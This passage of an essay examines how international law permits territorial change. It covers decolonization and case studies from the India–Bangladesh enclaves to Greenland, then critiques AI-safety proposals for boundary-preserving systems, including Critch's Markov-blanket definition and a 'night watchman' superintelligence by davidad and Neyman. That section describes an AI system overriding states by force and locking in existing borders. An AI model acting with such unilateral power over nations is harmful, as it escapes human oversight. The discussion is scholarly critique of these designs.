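The General Assembly went much further on 14 December 1960, when it passed Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none with nine abstentions. The resolution called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of the colonies and ruled out lack of preparation as an excuse for delay. In 1970 the Assembly added that a colony has a legal status separate from the territory of the state that administers it. Britain could no longer claim that losing a colony violated its territorial integrity, since the colony had never been part of Britain. The Assembly rejected colonial title in general instead of judging the title to each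 colony, and so avoided the arguments about treaties and old wars that had defeated Bolivia.

Resolution 1514 was only a recommendation, although the International Court of Justice treated it as a statement of customary law in its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands. The resolution cannot have caused most of the decolonization of 1960, because the UN had already admitted 17 new members that autumn before adopting it. Colonial powers left mainly because staying had become too expensive or, as in Algeria, too bloody. Portugal ignored the resolution until army officers overthrew its government in 1974.

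The Assembly acted most boldly against South Africa, which had administered South West Africa under a League mandate. In 1966 the Assembly declared the mandate over, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's presence there was illegal. South Africa thus lost its right to the territory without consenting, although it stayed there until 1990.

The law thus turned against the largest colonial powers of 1945 while they were losing their colonies. But the resolution that condemned colonial rule also condemned any attempt to disrupt "the national unity and the territorial integrity of a country". In July 1964 the members of the Organization of African Unity pledged to respect the frontiers they had at independence. Somalia rejected the pledge, as did Morocco, which had territorial claims of its own. Almost everywhere else in Africa, the governments on both sides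 of the colonial borders had now consented to them.

Governments also disagreed about what counted as a colony. In the early 1950s Belgium argued that the duties of colonial powers should extend to indigenous peoples inside independent states. Belgium was trying to embarrass its critics, but its argument had merit. In December 1960 the Assembly decided that the duties applied, on the face of it, to territories that were geographically separate from the ruling state and ethnically or culturally distinct from it. Most of these territories were overseas, and the peoples Russia had conquered by land did not qualify.

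Voters did sometimes divide a territory before independence. Boonen mentions the British-run part of Cameroon, where the north joined Nigeria and the south joined the Republic of Cameroon, and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands in the Pacific, which became two states. But when Mayotte voted to stay French while the rest of the Comoros became independent in 1975, the Assembly put the former colony's unity ahead of the islanders' wishes and condemned France for dividing the country.

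The charge that bans on force serve the powers that already hold territory therefore survives decolonization, but it applies to different holders. Most of the new holders were not powers in any ordinary sense. Mali and Burkina Faso were among the poorest countries in the world, and neither could have relied on its army to keep its land. The complaint that rules against force serve the strong thus fits postcolonial Africa badly, and it is more accurate to say that such rules serve whoever governs a recognised state when its borders are fixed.

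The people with the most reason to complain are groups that a colonial border divided or placed under a government they did not choose. They cannot sue in the International Court of Justice, which hears only states, or sign a treaty to move a border. African leaders in 1964 feared that one claim to redraw a border would lead to others, since almost every African country contained such groups.

Eritrea and South Sudan did win independence from African governments, but each took decades of war, followed by a referendum that the central government had accepted. Both new states took over old administrative boundaries. The line that separated northern from southern Sudan on 1 January 1956 is now an international border, parts of which the two governments still dispute.

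## Case studies: territory transferred by agreement, by vote or under pressure

A claimant that cannot force a holder to give up land must give it a reason to agree. According to Prospect's *Can borders be changed without war?* (2022), the Soviet bloc said during the Cold War that Europe's borders were permanent. NATO governments rejected only changes made by force, which left room for changes by agreement.

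Holders have agreed for very different reasons. The table compares eight cases, including two in which the claimant used threats or war.

| Territory | Who asked | Why the holder agreed | Residents' say | What the holder got | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Bangladesh enclaves | Both governments | It could barely govern them | Choice of citizenship | Enclaves on its own side | Settled since 2015 |
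| Kyrgyz–Tajik border | Both governments | Fear of more fighting | None | Land of similar size | Treaty signed in 2025 |
| Chagos Islands | Mauritius | Legal pressure on its base | None | 99 years of rights on Diego Garcia | Treaty not in force |
| Bakassi | Cameroon | Court judgment and UN mediation | None | Promises about residents' rights | Cameroonian since 2008 |
| Saar | West Germany | A vote, and hopes of partnership | Referendum | A canal and coal | German since 1957 |
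| Northern Ireland | Ireland and Irish nationalists | To help end a conflict | Any transfer needs a vote | Ireland dropped its claim | No poll yet |
| Donbas | Russia | It has not agreed | Constitution requires a referendum | Various offers | Talks deadlocked |
| Greenland | United States | To end threats | Vote in parliament | Confirmation of Danish sovereignty | Bases agreed, no transfer |

### Exchanges between neighbours

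Until 2015 India and Bangladesh held 162 enclaves, small pieces of land inside each other's territory. Most dated from an eighteenth-century settlement between the Mughal empire and the kingdom of Cooch Behar, and the partition of 1947 put an international border between them and the rest of their country. The state that owned an enclave could not easily reach it, and the state around it had no authority there, so most enclaves had no police, schools or electricity. Residents who walked to the nearest market usually entered a foreign country illegally.

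India had 111 enclaves in Bangladesh, covering about 17,160 acres, and Bangladesh had 51 in India, covering about 7,110 acres. Each enclave went to the country that surrounded it. India lost about 10,000 acres more than it gained and waived compensation for the difference. It wanted Bangladesh's help against separatists who had been operating from Bangladeshi soil, and better transit to its own north-eastern states.

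The two governments counted 51,549 people in the enclaves in 2011, including 37,334 in the Indian ones. Residents had no vote on the exchange, but they could either stay and take the citizenship of the country around them or keep their old citizenship and move. Fewer than a thousand moved to India, and nobody moved to Bangladesh. That suggests most residents accepted the change, though some may have stayed because they could not afford to leave their land.

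Even this exchange took 41 years. The two prime ministers agreed on it in 1974, and Bangladesh ratified the agreement the same year. India's Supreme Court had ruled in 1960 that the government could not cede land without amending the constitution, and politicians in the border states opposed giving up any land. The Bharatiya Janata Party helped block an amendment in 2013. It changed its position once in power, and parliament passed the amendment in May 2015 with no votes against.

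The exchange was positive peaceful change by almost any standard, and it outlasted the Bangladeshi government that completed it. It is also a counterexample to The National Interest's essay *Territorial Sovereignty*, which argues that fixed borders leave states no incentive to negotiate new ones. India and Bangladesh had an incentive because the old border was a nuisance to both. The essay proposes that other states recognise limited adjustments in frontier zones, but nobody objected to this one under the existing rules.

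Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan could not settle their border by uti possidetis, because Soviet officials had drawn the line differently in different decades and each government relied on the maps that suited it. Border fighting killed more than 50 people in April 2021 and more than 100 in September 2022. The heads of the two security services then negotiated a line about 970 kilometres long, and the presidents signed the treaty in Bishkek on 13 March 2025.

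Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan exchanged land of similar size and agreed to share some roads and water facilities. Neither could expect the deal to make the other much stronger, so the treaty did not raise the fear that Dunn thought would stop any state from agreeing to give up territory. The Kyrgyz village of Dostuk went to Tajikistan, and the Kyrgyz government promised the villagers new homes.

Neither government held a vote among the people along the border. There was little open protest, but this is weak evidence of consent. In 2022 Kyrgyz police arrested more than twenty critics of an earlier border deal with Uzbekistan, and Tajikistan tolerates even less dissent. The treaty was lawful and both states consented to it, so it counts as positive peaceful change between governments. Whether the change is also positive for the people of Dostuk depends partly on their new homes. It is too early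 to know whether the treaty will last.

### The Chagos Islands

Mauritius had much less to offer Britain, and no way to threaten it. Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence. It then removed the whole population, between 1,500 and 2,000 people, so that the United States could build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Mauritian ministers had agreed to the separation in return for £3 million, but they were negotiating with the government that ruled them.

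Britain does not let other Commonwealth states sue it in the International Court of Justice, so Mauritius persuaded the General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion. In February 2019 the Court advised, by 13 votes to 1, that the separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius was not based on the free will of the people concerned. It concluded that Britain had therefore never lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius and had to leave the islands as rapidly as possible. The Assembly voted 116 to 6 to give Britain six months to leave. Britain replied that the opinion was not binding and kept control of the islands.

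Britain opened talks with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands in November 2022, after an international maritime tribunal had treated the islands as Mauritian. British ministers feared that further rulings would make the base on Diego Garcia hard to run. Under the treaty of May 2025, Mauritius would gain sovereignty over all the islands, while Britain would keep extensive rights on Diego Garcia for 99 years and pay Mauritius about £101 million a year on average. Britain was willing to give up the islands and pay Mauritius as well because the base mattered far more to it than sovereignty did.

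Neither Britain nor Mauritius gave the Chagossians a vote. The treaty would let Mauritius resettle the outer islands but not Diego Garcia, where many of the older exiles were born. Two women born there won an injunction in London that delayed the signing by a few hours. According to the Dominican Republic Post's *UK-Mauritius Chagos sovereignty deal stalls amid fears of further delays* (2026), mourners in Mauritius scattered sand from Chagos in the tomb of an elder who had hoped to die there.

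The treaty has still not taken effect. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) explains that the British Parliament did not pass the necessary legislation and that the United States withdrew its earlier support. The two governments had quarrelled over Greenland, and Britain had refused to let American forces use Diego Garcia for offensive operations against Iran.

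Donald Trump called the Chagos treaty a "terrible deal" when he met the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 22 September 2026. The next day Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said officials were reviewing the treaty and "can't go ahead without American support", as Melley reports in *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). American consent matters legally as well as politically because Britain promised the United States in 1966 that the islands would stay under British sovereignty. Santos (2026), in *Chagos Islands Deal Review*, considers the treaty stalled but not legally dead. In October the acting prime minister of Mauritius repeated that the islands had always been Mauritian, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos : échéance initiale confirmée au mois prochain* (2026).

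In *The New Age of Secession*, Less argues that the great powers ultimately decide where borders lie. The current state of the Chagos treaty supports this. The advisory opinion made it harder for Britain to refuse to hand over the islands, but the United States could make it even harder for Britain to agree. However, no great power arranged the exchange of territory between India and Bangladesh.

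Mauritius could also make a legal argument that few other claimants can use, that Britain's possession of the Chagos Islands left decolonization unfinished. Bolivia, by contrast, had to challenge a valid treaty. If the treaty between Britain and Mauritius takes effect, the transfer will be positive peaceful change for the two states, but Chagossians who wanted a vote, or a return to Diego Garcia, will have reason to disagree.

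### Nigeria's withdrawal from Bakassi

Bakassi is a swampy peninsula on the Gulf of Guinea, close to offshore oil. Nigerian troops moved in at the end of 1993, and Cameroon went to the International Court of Justice a few months later. In a binding judgment in October 2002, the judges decided by thirteen votes to three that the peninsula belonged to Cameroon under a 1913 treaty between Britain and Germany, which then ruled Nigeria and Cameroon respectively. They rejected Nigeria's argument that Britain had only protected the local kings and chiefs and could not give away their land.

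Nigeria at first said it could not accept the ruling, and the Security Council did not enforce it. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, brought the two presidents together and set up a commission to work out the details. In June 2006 Nigeria agreed to withdraw, with Britain, France, Germany and the United States signing as witnesses. Its troops left that August and its last officials two years later.

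Nigeria had about eight times Cameroon's population and could probably have stayed on the Bakassi peninsula, but it withdrew without receiving any payment. Its president, Olusegun Obasanjo, seems to have cared more about the country's standing as a regional leader than about the peninsula, and withdrawing in stages made the decision easier to defend at home.

Most people in Bakassi regarded themselves as Nigerian, and neither government asked whether they wanted the territory transferred to Cameroon. Cameroon promised not to make them leave or change their nationality, and it accepted special rules for the area until 2013. Many left anyway, and some spent years in Nigerian camps with poor conditions. The Nigerian Senate declared the handover illegal in 2007, but the government did not ask the International Court of Justice to revise its judgment before the deadline in 2012.

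Nigeria's withdrawal was lawful and has lasted, but it is a poor example of a border being revised. The Court found that the border had been in the same place since 1913 and that Nigeria was on Cameroon's side of it. A case that enforces an existing border could not have helped Bolivia or the residents of Bakassi. The handover is positive peaceful change only if one thinks legality can make up for the lack of the residents' consent.

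### The Saar and Northern Ireland

Voters had more influence in the Saar, a coal region that France separated from the rest of occupied Germany after 1945 and joined to its own economy. West Germany wanted it back. In October 1954 the two governments agreed to make the Saar autonomous under European supervision if its inhabitants approved.

On 23 October 1955, 67.7 percent of Saar voters rejected autonomy. The ballot did not offer the option of joining West Germany, although most of them wanted that and Prospect describes the result as a vote for it. The agreement did not say what should follow a rejection, so France could have tried to keep the existing arrangement. It opened talks instead, and the Saar joined West Germany on 1 January 1957.

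By then France wanted West Germany as a partner. The two countries had already put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, much as Mitrany had recommended, so ownership of the mines mattered less than it had in 1945. West Germany also made valuable concessions to France. It agreed to help build a canal on the Moselle for the steelworks of Lorraine and to let French companies go on mining coal under part of the Saar for 25 years. The transfer satisfied the governments and most of the voters, which makes it one of the clearest examples of positive peaceful change.

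Unlike the Saar, where the vote was a single event, Northern Ireland has a standing rule, which Britain and Ireland agreed on in the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998. Under the Northern Ireland Act of the same year, the territory remains in the United Kingdom unless a majority of those voting in a poll choose a united Ireland. The British secretary of state for Northern Ireland may call a poll, and must call one if a majority for unity appears likely. Polls must be at least seven years apart. If voters choose unity, the British government must put to Parliament the proposals it agrees with Ireland for carrying out that decision.

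Britain committed itself to hand Northern Ireland to Ireland if the inhabitants voted for it, without knowing whether or when they would. Hardly any other state has made such a promise about its own territory. The four powers made a similar promise about Italy's former colonies, but that land was not their own. Because the result in Northern Ireland depends on votes rather than military strength, Ireland's small army does not weaken its chances. If voters rejected the transfer, they could vote on it again after seven years.

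Other standing procedures usually concern independence and leave more power with the state that holds the territory. Greenland's 2009 self-government law, for example, lets Greenlanders decide to become independent, but the Danish parliament must consent to the final agreement.

Britain had less reason than most states holding disputed territory to refuse a transfer. Its ministers had said since 1990 that it had no selfish strategic or economic interest in Northern Ireland, and both governments wanted to end a conflict that had killed about 3,500 people. Under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, Ireland gave up its constitutional claim to the north, and nationalists accepted that Irish unity would need a majority there. Voters approved the agreement by 71 percent in Northern Ireland and 94 percent in the Republic.

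The Irish Republican Army's violence, which critics could say secured this procedure, explains some of the urgency but not the idea itself. Britain had already held a border poll in 1973, which most nationalists boycotted, and in a 1985 treaty with Ireland it had promised to legislate for unity if a majority wanted it.

The weakest part of the rule is how a referendum gets called. A minister in the British government, which holds the territory, judges whether a majority for Irish unity is likely, and the law does not specify what evidence counts. Raymond McCord, a victims' campaigner, asked the courts to make the government publish its criteria, but Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal refused in 2020. A minister who ignored clear evidence would break the law, but ministers could argue for years about whether the evidence was clear.

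The seven-year rule sets only a minimum gap between polls. The government does not have to hold one every seven years, and no secretary of state has yet called the first. The agreement also provides no poll by which Northern Ireland could return to the United Kingdom after joining Ireland. Joining Ireland under these rules would be positive peaceful change, although a very narrow majority would leave almost half the voters in a state they had not chosen.

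### Donbas in the peace talks

Russia is fighting for the territory it wants. It already occupies most of Donbas, the eastern Ukrainian regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, and demands the part that Ukraine still holds. Between mid-October and mid-November 2026, news reports described four different American approaches:

- The United States pressed Ukraine to withdraw from both regions and offered nothing in return, according to an unnamed Ukrainian official cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. demands Ukraine withdraw forces from Donbas, offers no concessions* (2026).
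- A plan described in Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) would have made Donbas a demilitarized zone. Ukraine would have given up joining NATO in return for investment and membership of the European Union, and Russia would have got lighter sanctions.
- American negotiators suggested redrawing the boundaries of the two regions inside Ukraine, as reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026). Vladimir Putin could then have claimed all of Donbas on paper, while Ukraine kept its cities.
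- The Americans asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas if it could join NATO. Vlahos (2026), in *US Proposes Ceding Donbas for NATO Membership, Zelenskyy says*, quotes the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, as saying that they had never raised this before.

None of these had produced an agreement by early December. On 25 November the American envoy Jared Kushner said the talks had reached an impasse over territory, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine–U.S.–Russia talks deadlocked over territory, Kushner says* (2026). But the United States and Ukraine seemed to be making progress on security. Meduza's *Trump envoy Jared Kushner says the U.S. and Ukraine are moving closer* (2026) reported on 1 December that Kushner said they were "moving closer to a shared vision" of it. He and fellow envoy Steve Witkoff then met the British, French and German national security advisers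 in Washington. Witkoff called the talks "productive", according to Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers* (2026).

Security guarantees could make a withdrawal more acceptable to Ukrainians, since the proposal they disliked least in the Kyiv institute's experiment had Western troops deploying first. But Putin has so far rejected both foreign troops in Ukraine and any retreat from his territorial demands, according to .týždeň's *Putin odmieta ustúpiť zo svojich územných požiadaviek* (2026).

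Redrawing the regional boundaries is the most inventive of the four ideas, because it would let Putin announce a victory without Ukraine giving up any ground. It would satisfy him only if he cares more about announcing a victory than about taking the cities. Those cities are part of Ukraine's main defensive line, so giving them up could leave Ukraine exposed, as the Munich Agreement left Czechoslovakia.

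A transfer of this land would not be positive peaceful change, because Ukraine would be giving it up to stop an invasion. After years of fighting, it would hardly be negative peaceful change either. A peace settlement might still be better than more fighting. Ukraine's constitution requires a national referendum on any change of territory. A yes vote would show that Ukrainians preferred the deal to the alternative, but it would not make their choice free.

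### The American demand for Greenland

In January 2026 the White House said that Trump was considering options, including the military, for acquiring Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. Later that month he demanded the island, "including right, title and ownership". The same day, the Associated Press reports in *Denmark says its sovereignty is not negotiable after Trump's Greenland about-turn*, he said he would not use force and dropped the tariffs he had threatened to impose on eight European countries to get it. After months of private negotiation, the leaders of the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in New York on 22 September.

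The *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* and two other governments transferred no territory. In its preamble, the three governments reaffirm Danish sovereignty and recognise Greenlanders as a people with the right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base at Pituffik and set up defense areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. It may also propose more areas, with the details subject to mutual agreement. American contracts for this work must go to Greenlandic firms as far as possible.

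The Greenland agreement with the US has no end date. If Greenland becomes independent, Denmark and the Greenlandic government must ensure that it stays in NATO and takes over Denmark's obligations, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Folketing approves Greenland agreement with the US* (2026). Greenlanders can still choose independence, but they have already accepted some of its conditions.

Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Pele Broberg, chair of the main pro-independence party, complained that Greenland had gained nothing economically (Rasmussen and Jacobsen, 2026, *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump*). The Danish parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none. The agreement takes effect once Denmark and Greenland formally notify the United States.

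People disagree about how much Denmark conceded in the Greenland security deal with the United States. Trump said it gave the United States "permanent control over security", according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026). Experts cited in Inquisitr's *Denmark's parliament backs US-Greenland security pact 109-0* (2026) thought it added little to the access the United States already had under a 1951 treaty. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a Danish political scientist quoted there, expected more American demands to follow. Trump did not answer when reporters asked whether acquiring Greenland was now ruled out, according to Amiri and Keaten's *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026).

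The agreement transferred no territory, but it changed the rights of the three parties. Both parliaments consented to it after months of threats, so it is closer to negative peaceful change. A cession of Greenland obtained the same way would also have been negative change. Denmark probably kept its title partly because attacking an ally would have harmed the United States so much, and partly because the United States could get most of what it needed for defense without owning the island.

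### What made holders willing

Several of these states found a way to separate ownership from use. Britain would keep its base, France kept mining coal, and Denmark kept Greenland while the United States gained bases there. India gave up land that was almost useless to it. Such a settlement is much harder in Donbas, where the land matters because people live there and Ukraine uses it to defend itself.

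A sensible exchange is not enough to guarantee agreement, as Chile and Bolivia found in the 1970s. Most of the cases here are well known because the parties reached an agreement, so they cannot show how often similar conditions lead to one. They do show that a state may give up territory without fearing an attack. India and Nigeria both gave up land to weaker neighbours that could not have taken it by force.

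The claim that international law provides almost no means of changing borders is therefore somewhat too strong. Governments can move a border by agreement, and have done so even when one of them lost land. A claimant with legal title can sometimes recover possession through a court, and a former colony can put legal pressure on the state holding the territory. But these methods do little for a claimant without title whose neighbour refuses to negotiate.

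The Northern Ireland rule comes closest to filling that gap, because Britain cannot lawfully refuse a transfer once a majority has voted for it. A government can therefore bind itself in this way over territory it regards as its own. However, Britain said it had no selfish interest in keeping Northern Ireland, and other governments may be less willing to make such a promise about territory they hold.

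## What proposals for boundary-preserving AI say about change

Some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that protect boundaries, from the skin of a human body to the frontier of a state. They have worked much more on stopping violations than on how a boundary might lawfully move. Britain has promised to give up Northern Ireland if a majority there votes for it, but a later Parliament could break that promise. A powerful enough AI system could make a government keep such a promise, but it could also prevent any border from changing.

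Researchers who proposed boundary-preserving AI started from the problem that nobody knows how to give an AI system a complete and correct account of what people value. They looked for a simpler rule that would at least prevent the worst outcomes, and discussed it mostly on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality.

### Critch's definition of a boundary

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses "boundary" broadly. His examples, which Chris Lakin collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), include a cell membrane, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Lakin gives an example of the advantage in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. An AI system could respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without having to work out what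 the bacterium wants.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives a mathematical definition. He divides the complete state of the world at each moment *t* into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", is everything inside the boundary.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as a person's movements.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside mostly controls, such as the signals reaching a person's eyes.
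- E, the environment, is everything else.

Together A and P should form an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens the inside off from the outside. Someone who already knows the state of the inside and the blanket should learn almost nothing more about what the inside will do next by looking at the environment. Critch calls any failure of this screening "infiltration" and measures it as follows:

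Infil = Aggₜ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

"Mut" stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The terms after the vertical bar are what the observer already knows, and "Agg" combines the results over time, for example by averaging them. Infiltration is zero if every outside influence arrives through P. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures how much information about the inside leaks out other than through the system's actions, for example if somebody could read a person's mind directly. Real boundaries always leak a little, so Critch only asks for both numbers to be low.

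Critch also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. A living system's decision rule takes the present state of V, A and P and gives the probabilities of its next internal state and actions. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule led Bailey to open up, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. The exchange of enclaves between India and Bangladesh passes this test easily, since both governments followed their own procedures.

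Threats are harder to classify. In September 1938, Hitler's demand reached Prague as a message. The Czechoslovak government considered it and gave way. On a literal reading, nothing bypassed the government's perceptions, so the infiltration was small. An AI system that measured only infiltration might stop an invasion but allow the threat of one, and so allow most negative peaceful change.

The measure also has no term for how land came to be inside a boundary. Critch models the world as a Markov chain, in which the past affects the future only through the present. The present still contains archives and memories, so evidence of a theft would survive, but infiltration does not depend on who owned the land before. If a state conquers a province, settles its own people there and redirects the roads and trade, the province may after some years behave like part of the conqueror. An observer looking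 for the best Markov blanket would then draw it around both. The same method could help some claimants, since it might have assigned the Indian and Bangladeshi enclaves to the countries that surrounded them. But a state that holds land can strengthen its ties there much more easily than a claimant without access to it.

Critch speculates that groups of living systems tend to develop shared rules for respecting boundaries, because boundaries are easier to agree on than more personal preferences. The European empires that Goettlich studied respected one another's colonies in much this way while they conquered other peoples. So even if Critch is right, powerful agents may agree to respect only one another's boundaries.

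### A minimal rule for the first powerful systems

David Dalrymple, a researcher based in Britain and known as davidad, made boundaries part of a plan for controlling AI. In December 2022 he proposed an "Open Agency Architecture", in which people would check an AI system's plans against a formal model of the world before carrying them out. One of its assumptions is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which Lakin's compilation quotes. Under this hypothesis, there is a set of features of possible futures, simple enough for humans to understand, such that humanity very probably survives if they all stay near zero, and people could keep them at zero using technology that science can already foresee.

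Boundary violations are davidad's main candidates for these features, but he does not think they would be enough. When a reader asked whether destroying all of someone's food would count as a violation, he said it almost surely would not, and that a safe system would need separate goals such as clean water and food.

Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, presents the idea as a minimal morality for early AI systems ("MVP" is business jargon for the simplest product worth releasing). Lakin would prefer an AI that fully understood human values, but thinks it may be easier to remove the danger of extinction first and work out the rest later. Governments took the same approach in 1928, when they banned war and put off creating procedures for peaceful change. Lakin's second stage may be just as hard to reach, because people whose holdings the first system protected would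 have little reason to hurry.

In 2022 davidad suggested enforcing boundaries with a "night watchman", a single AI system strong enough to guarantee everyone's basic security and designed to do nothing more. It would judge the world by its worst-treated citizen, based on how badly others had violated that person's boundaries and how far they fell short of a baseline of natural resources. Because only the worst case counts, the system could not offset one violation by protecting a thousand other people better.

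The resource baseline is the part of these proposals most likely to help people who have little, since it might require large holders to give something up. But its effect depends on who sets the baseline and whether taking land from an owner to meet it counts as a violation. It would not have helped Bolivia much, because a country can have enough natural resources and still want its coast back.

Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, independently reached a similar idea and applied it mainly to states. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) Neyman's watchman would prevent invasions of one country by another, genocide, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn it that the attack would fail. If Russia attacked anyway, the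 watchman would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone.

### Which boundaries count, and as of what date

| Proposal | Whose boundaries | As of what date | Can consent move them? | If the holder refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Living systems, from cells to states | Not specified | Yes, if the owner's decision rule allows it | No procedure |
| davidad | Humans first, perhaps nations and institutions | Not specified | He wants this but lacks the mathematics | No procedure |
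| Lakin | People and nations, possibly property | Not specified | Often | No procedure |
| Neyman | Mainly sovereign states | In effect, when the watchman starts work | Yes, without extortion | No procedure for borders |

None of the four contains a revision procedure, a way for a claimant to have a boundary reconsidered against the holder's wishes. Even changes the holder wants are hard to accommodate. In a dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad gives the example of a patient who consents to surgery. An overzealous protector would see a blade about to break the skin and stop the surgeon. To prevent this, the system would need what he calls "boundary protocols", rules for recognising permission. He thought Critch's vision of such protocols would be better than his own approach if it worked, but he did not see how to write the mathematics.

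The harms that a boundary-preserving system can prevent depend on which boundary it protects. According to an April 2023 explanation of his plan, davidad thought the system probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer. A tumour grows inside the patient's Markov blanket, the boundary that the system exists to protect, so removing the tumour would mean crossing that boundary. The system could deal with violence and pandemics, which come from outside.

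If states have protected boundaries too, then a government that persecutes a minority is like the tumour, because the harm happens inside the border and an AI system would have to cross the border to stop it. If only people have protected boundaries, the system could act, because the government is violating its victims' bodies. A similar choice arose with the League Covenant, which limited its guarantee to "external" aggression. A system that protects both people and states needs a rule for when the two conflict, especially when a region wants to secede. Neyman's watchman would prevent genocide, but the proposal doesn't clearly answer a reader's question about what it would do if the threatened group tried to form its own state.

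The choice of date may matter even more. In the comments on Lakin's post about membranes, a reader asked davidad whether enclosing someone's house in concrete with the person inside would be a violation. Davidad thought it probably would, because people can normally walk out into the street. But if the person was already effectively a prisoner, he thought more concrete would not be a further violation.

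His answer follows from his definition of a violation as a change for the worse compared with what would have happened otherwise. Someone already confined therefore has less to lose. People living under occupation when an AI system starts operating are in the same position as the prisoner. The system would count a new conquest as a violation, but it could treat an old one as part of the normal state of the world.

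If such a system had begun protecting existing borders in January 1941, Germany would have kept Paris. Using the borders of 31 August 1939 instead would have freed Paris and Warsaw but left Prague under German control. Using the borders of January 1938 would have restored Czechoslovakia and Austria but kept Kenya under British rule. Any choice of date would protect some conquests, and choosing an earlier one would not necessarily protect fewer.

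International law has this problem too, but the UN Charter gives it a cut-off for treaties imposed by force. Without a stated date, a boundary-preserving system would probably start from the situation on the day its builders switched it on. States would then have a strong reason to seize land shortly before that day. Announcing the system in advance might therefore cause some of the wars it was meant to prevent, unless the designers chose a date in the past and convinced everyone that they would keep to it.

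### Hitler's boundaries in 1940

In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a forum exchange about davidad's hypothesis, a critic argued that no simple rule about boundaries could be enough for ethics. For example, the critic said, killing Hitler in 1940 would have violated his boundaries but been right. Someone, apparently Lakin, replied that the theory might need to minimise the net number of violations, but disliked this answer because it came close to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best total consequences, and left the question open.

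A rule could avoid part of this problem by protecting an aggressor's body and original territory, but not what the aggressor has taken. Police often treat a burglar this way, recovering the stolen goods without killing him. In February 2023 davidad wrote that a night watchman should perhaps only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". If that means Hitler's body and Germany's original territory, the watchman could still drive German troops out of France. But it would again need a date or some other test of ownership to establish that France was not Germany's.

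A system that minimised net violations would have more freedom to reverse a conquest, but it would also have to decide whether to believe a claimant who argued that a short war now would prevent decades of oppression. Governments have often made that argument dishonestly, so designers have good reason to want a firm rule that does not depend on such forecasts.

In the same critic's economic example, an AI system might take over the whole economy without touching anyone, wait until people could no longer run it themselves, and then stop maintaining the machines that kept them alive. The reply suggested that this would be theft if the AI had promised support, because breaking a promise takes something from the person who relied on it. Bolivia made a similar argument about Chile's offers to negotiate, and the International Court of Justice rejected it because Chile had never bound itself to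 negotiate. A boundary rule that included promises would need the same kind of law to determine which statements are binding.

### The night watchman and the last resort

In the bargaining model, Neyman's watchman would cut every claimant's chance of winning a war to almost zero. Holders would no longer have to concede anything to avoid war, however strong the claimant. Weak holders would gain most. Finland, for example, would have kept its territory in 1940. Their protection would also be more reliable than it is under the UN Charter, because no great power could veto the watchman's response.

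If a watchman prevented war, claimants would be left with whatever the holder chose to offer. One reader of Neyman's proposal pointed out that war is now the last resort in disputes between states, so a lot depends on what replaces it. For land on Earth, the reader suggested "present property rights + no war". This rule is simple, and probably the only one that all existing holders would accept. It also makes present holdings the starting point of every later negotiation, much as Carr's critics of the League had complained.

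Neyman does provide ways to change the watchman itself. The world's major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. The conditions for doing so should not name any particular country, since today's powers may not matter in a century. To settle unclear cases, the watchman might simulate a panel of people or work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. A small state with a good claim to a neighbour's land could not start any of these procedures, and the bargain would weigh its claim by its power.

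Strong states could also obtain exceptions when the agreement is negotiated. Neyman would prefer the watchman to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but accepts that China might join only if the agreement exempted such an invasion. Neyman cites the US Constitution, whose framers had to deal with the slave trade, as an example of successful compromise. The comparison counts against the proposal, because that compromise held the union together by sacrificing the interests of enslaved people, who had no part in the negotiations, and an exception for Taiwan would sacrifice the interests of the Taiwanese.

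Yet Neyman recognizes the weakness of old agreements when discussing outer space. If England had traded its claims in Canada for the whole galaxy beyond Earth in 1700, Neyman thinks nobody should respect that treaty today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were giving away. Neyman therefore wants the watchman to stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. But similar objections apply to many treaties about land on Earth, including some that colonial powers made with local rulers, and the watchman would enforce the borders those treaties created.

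### Nozick's missing principle

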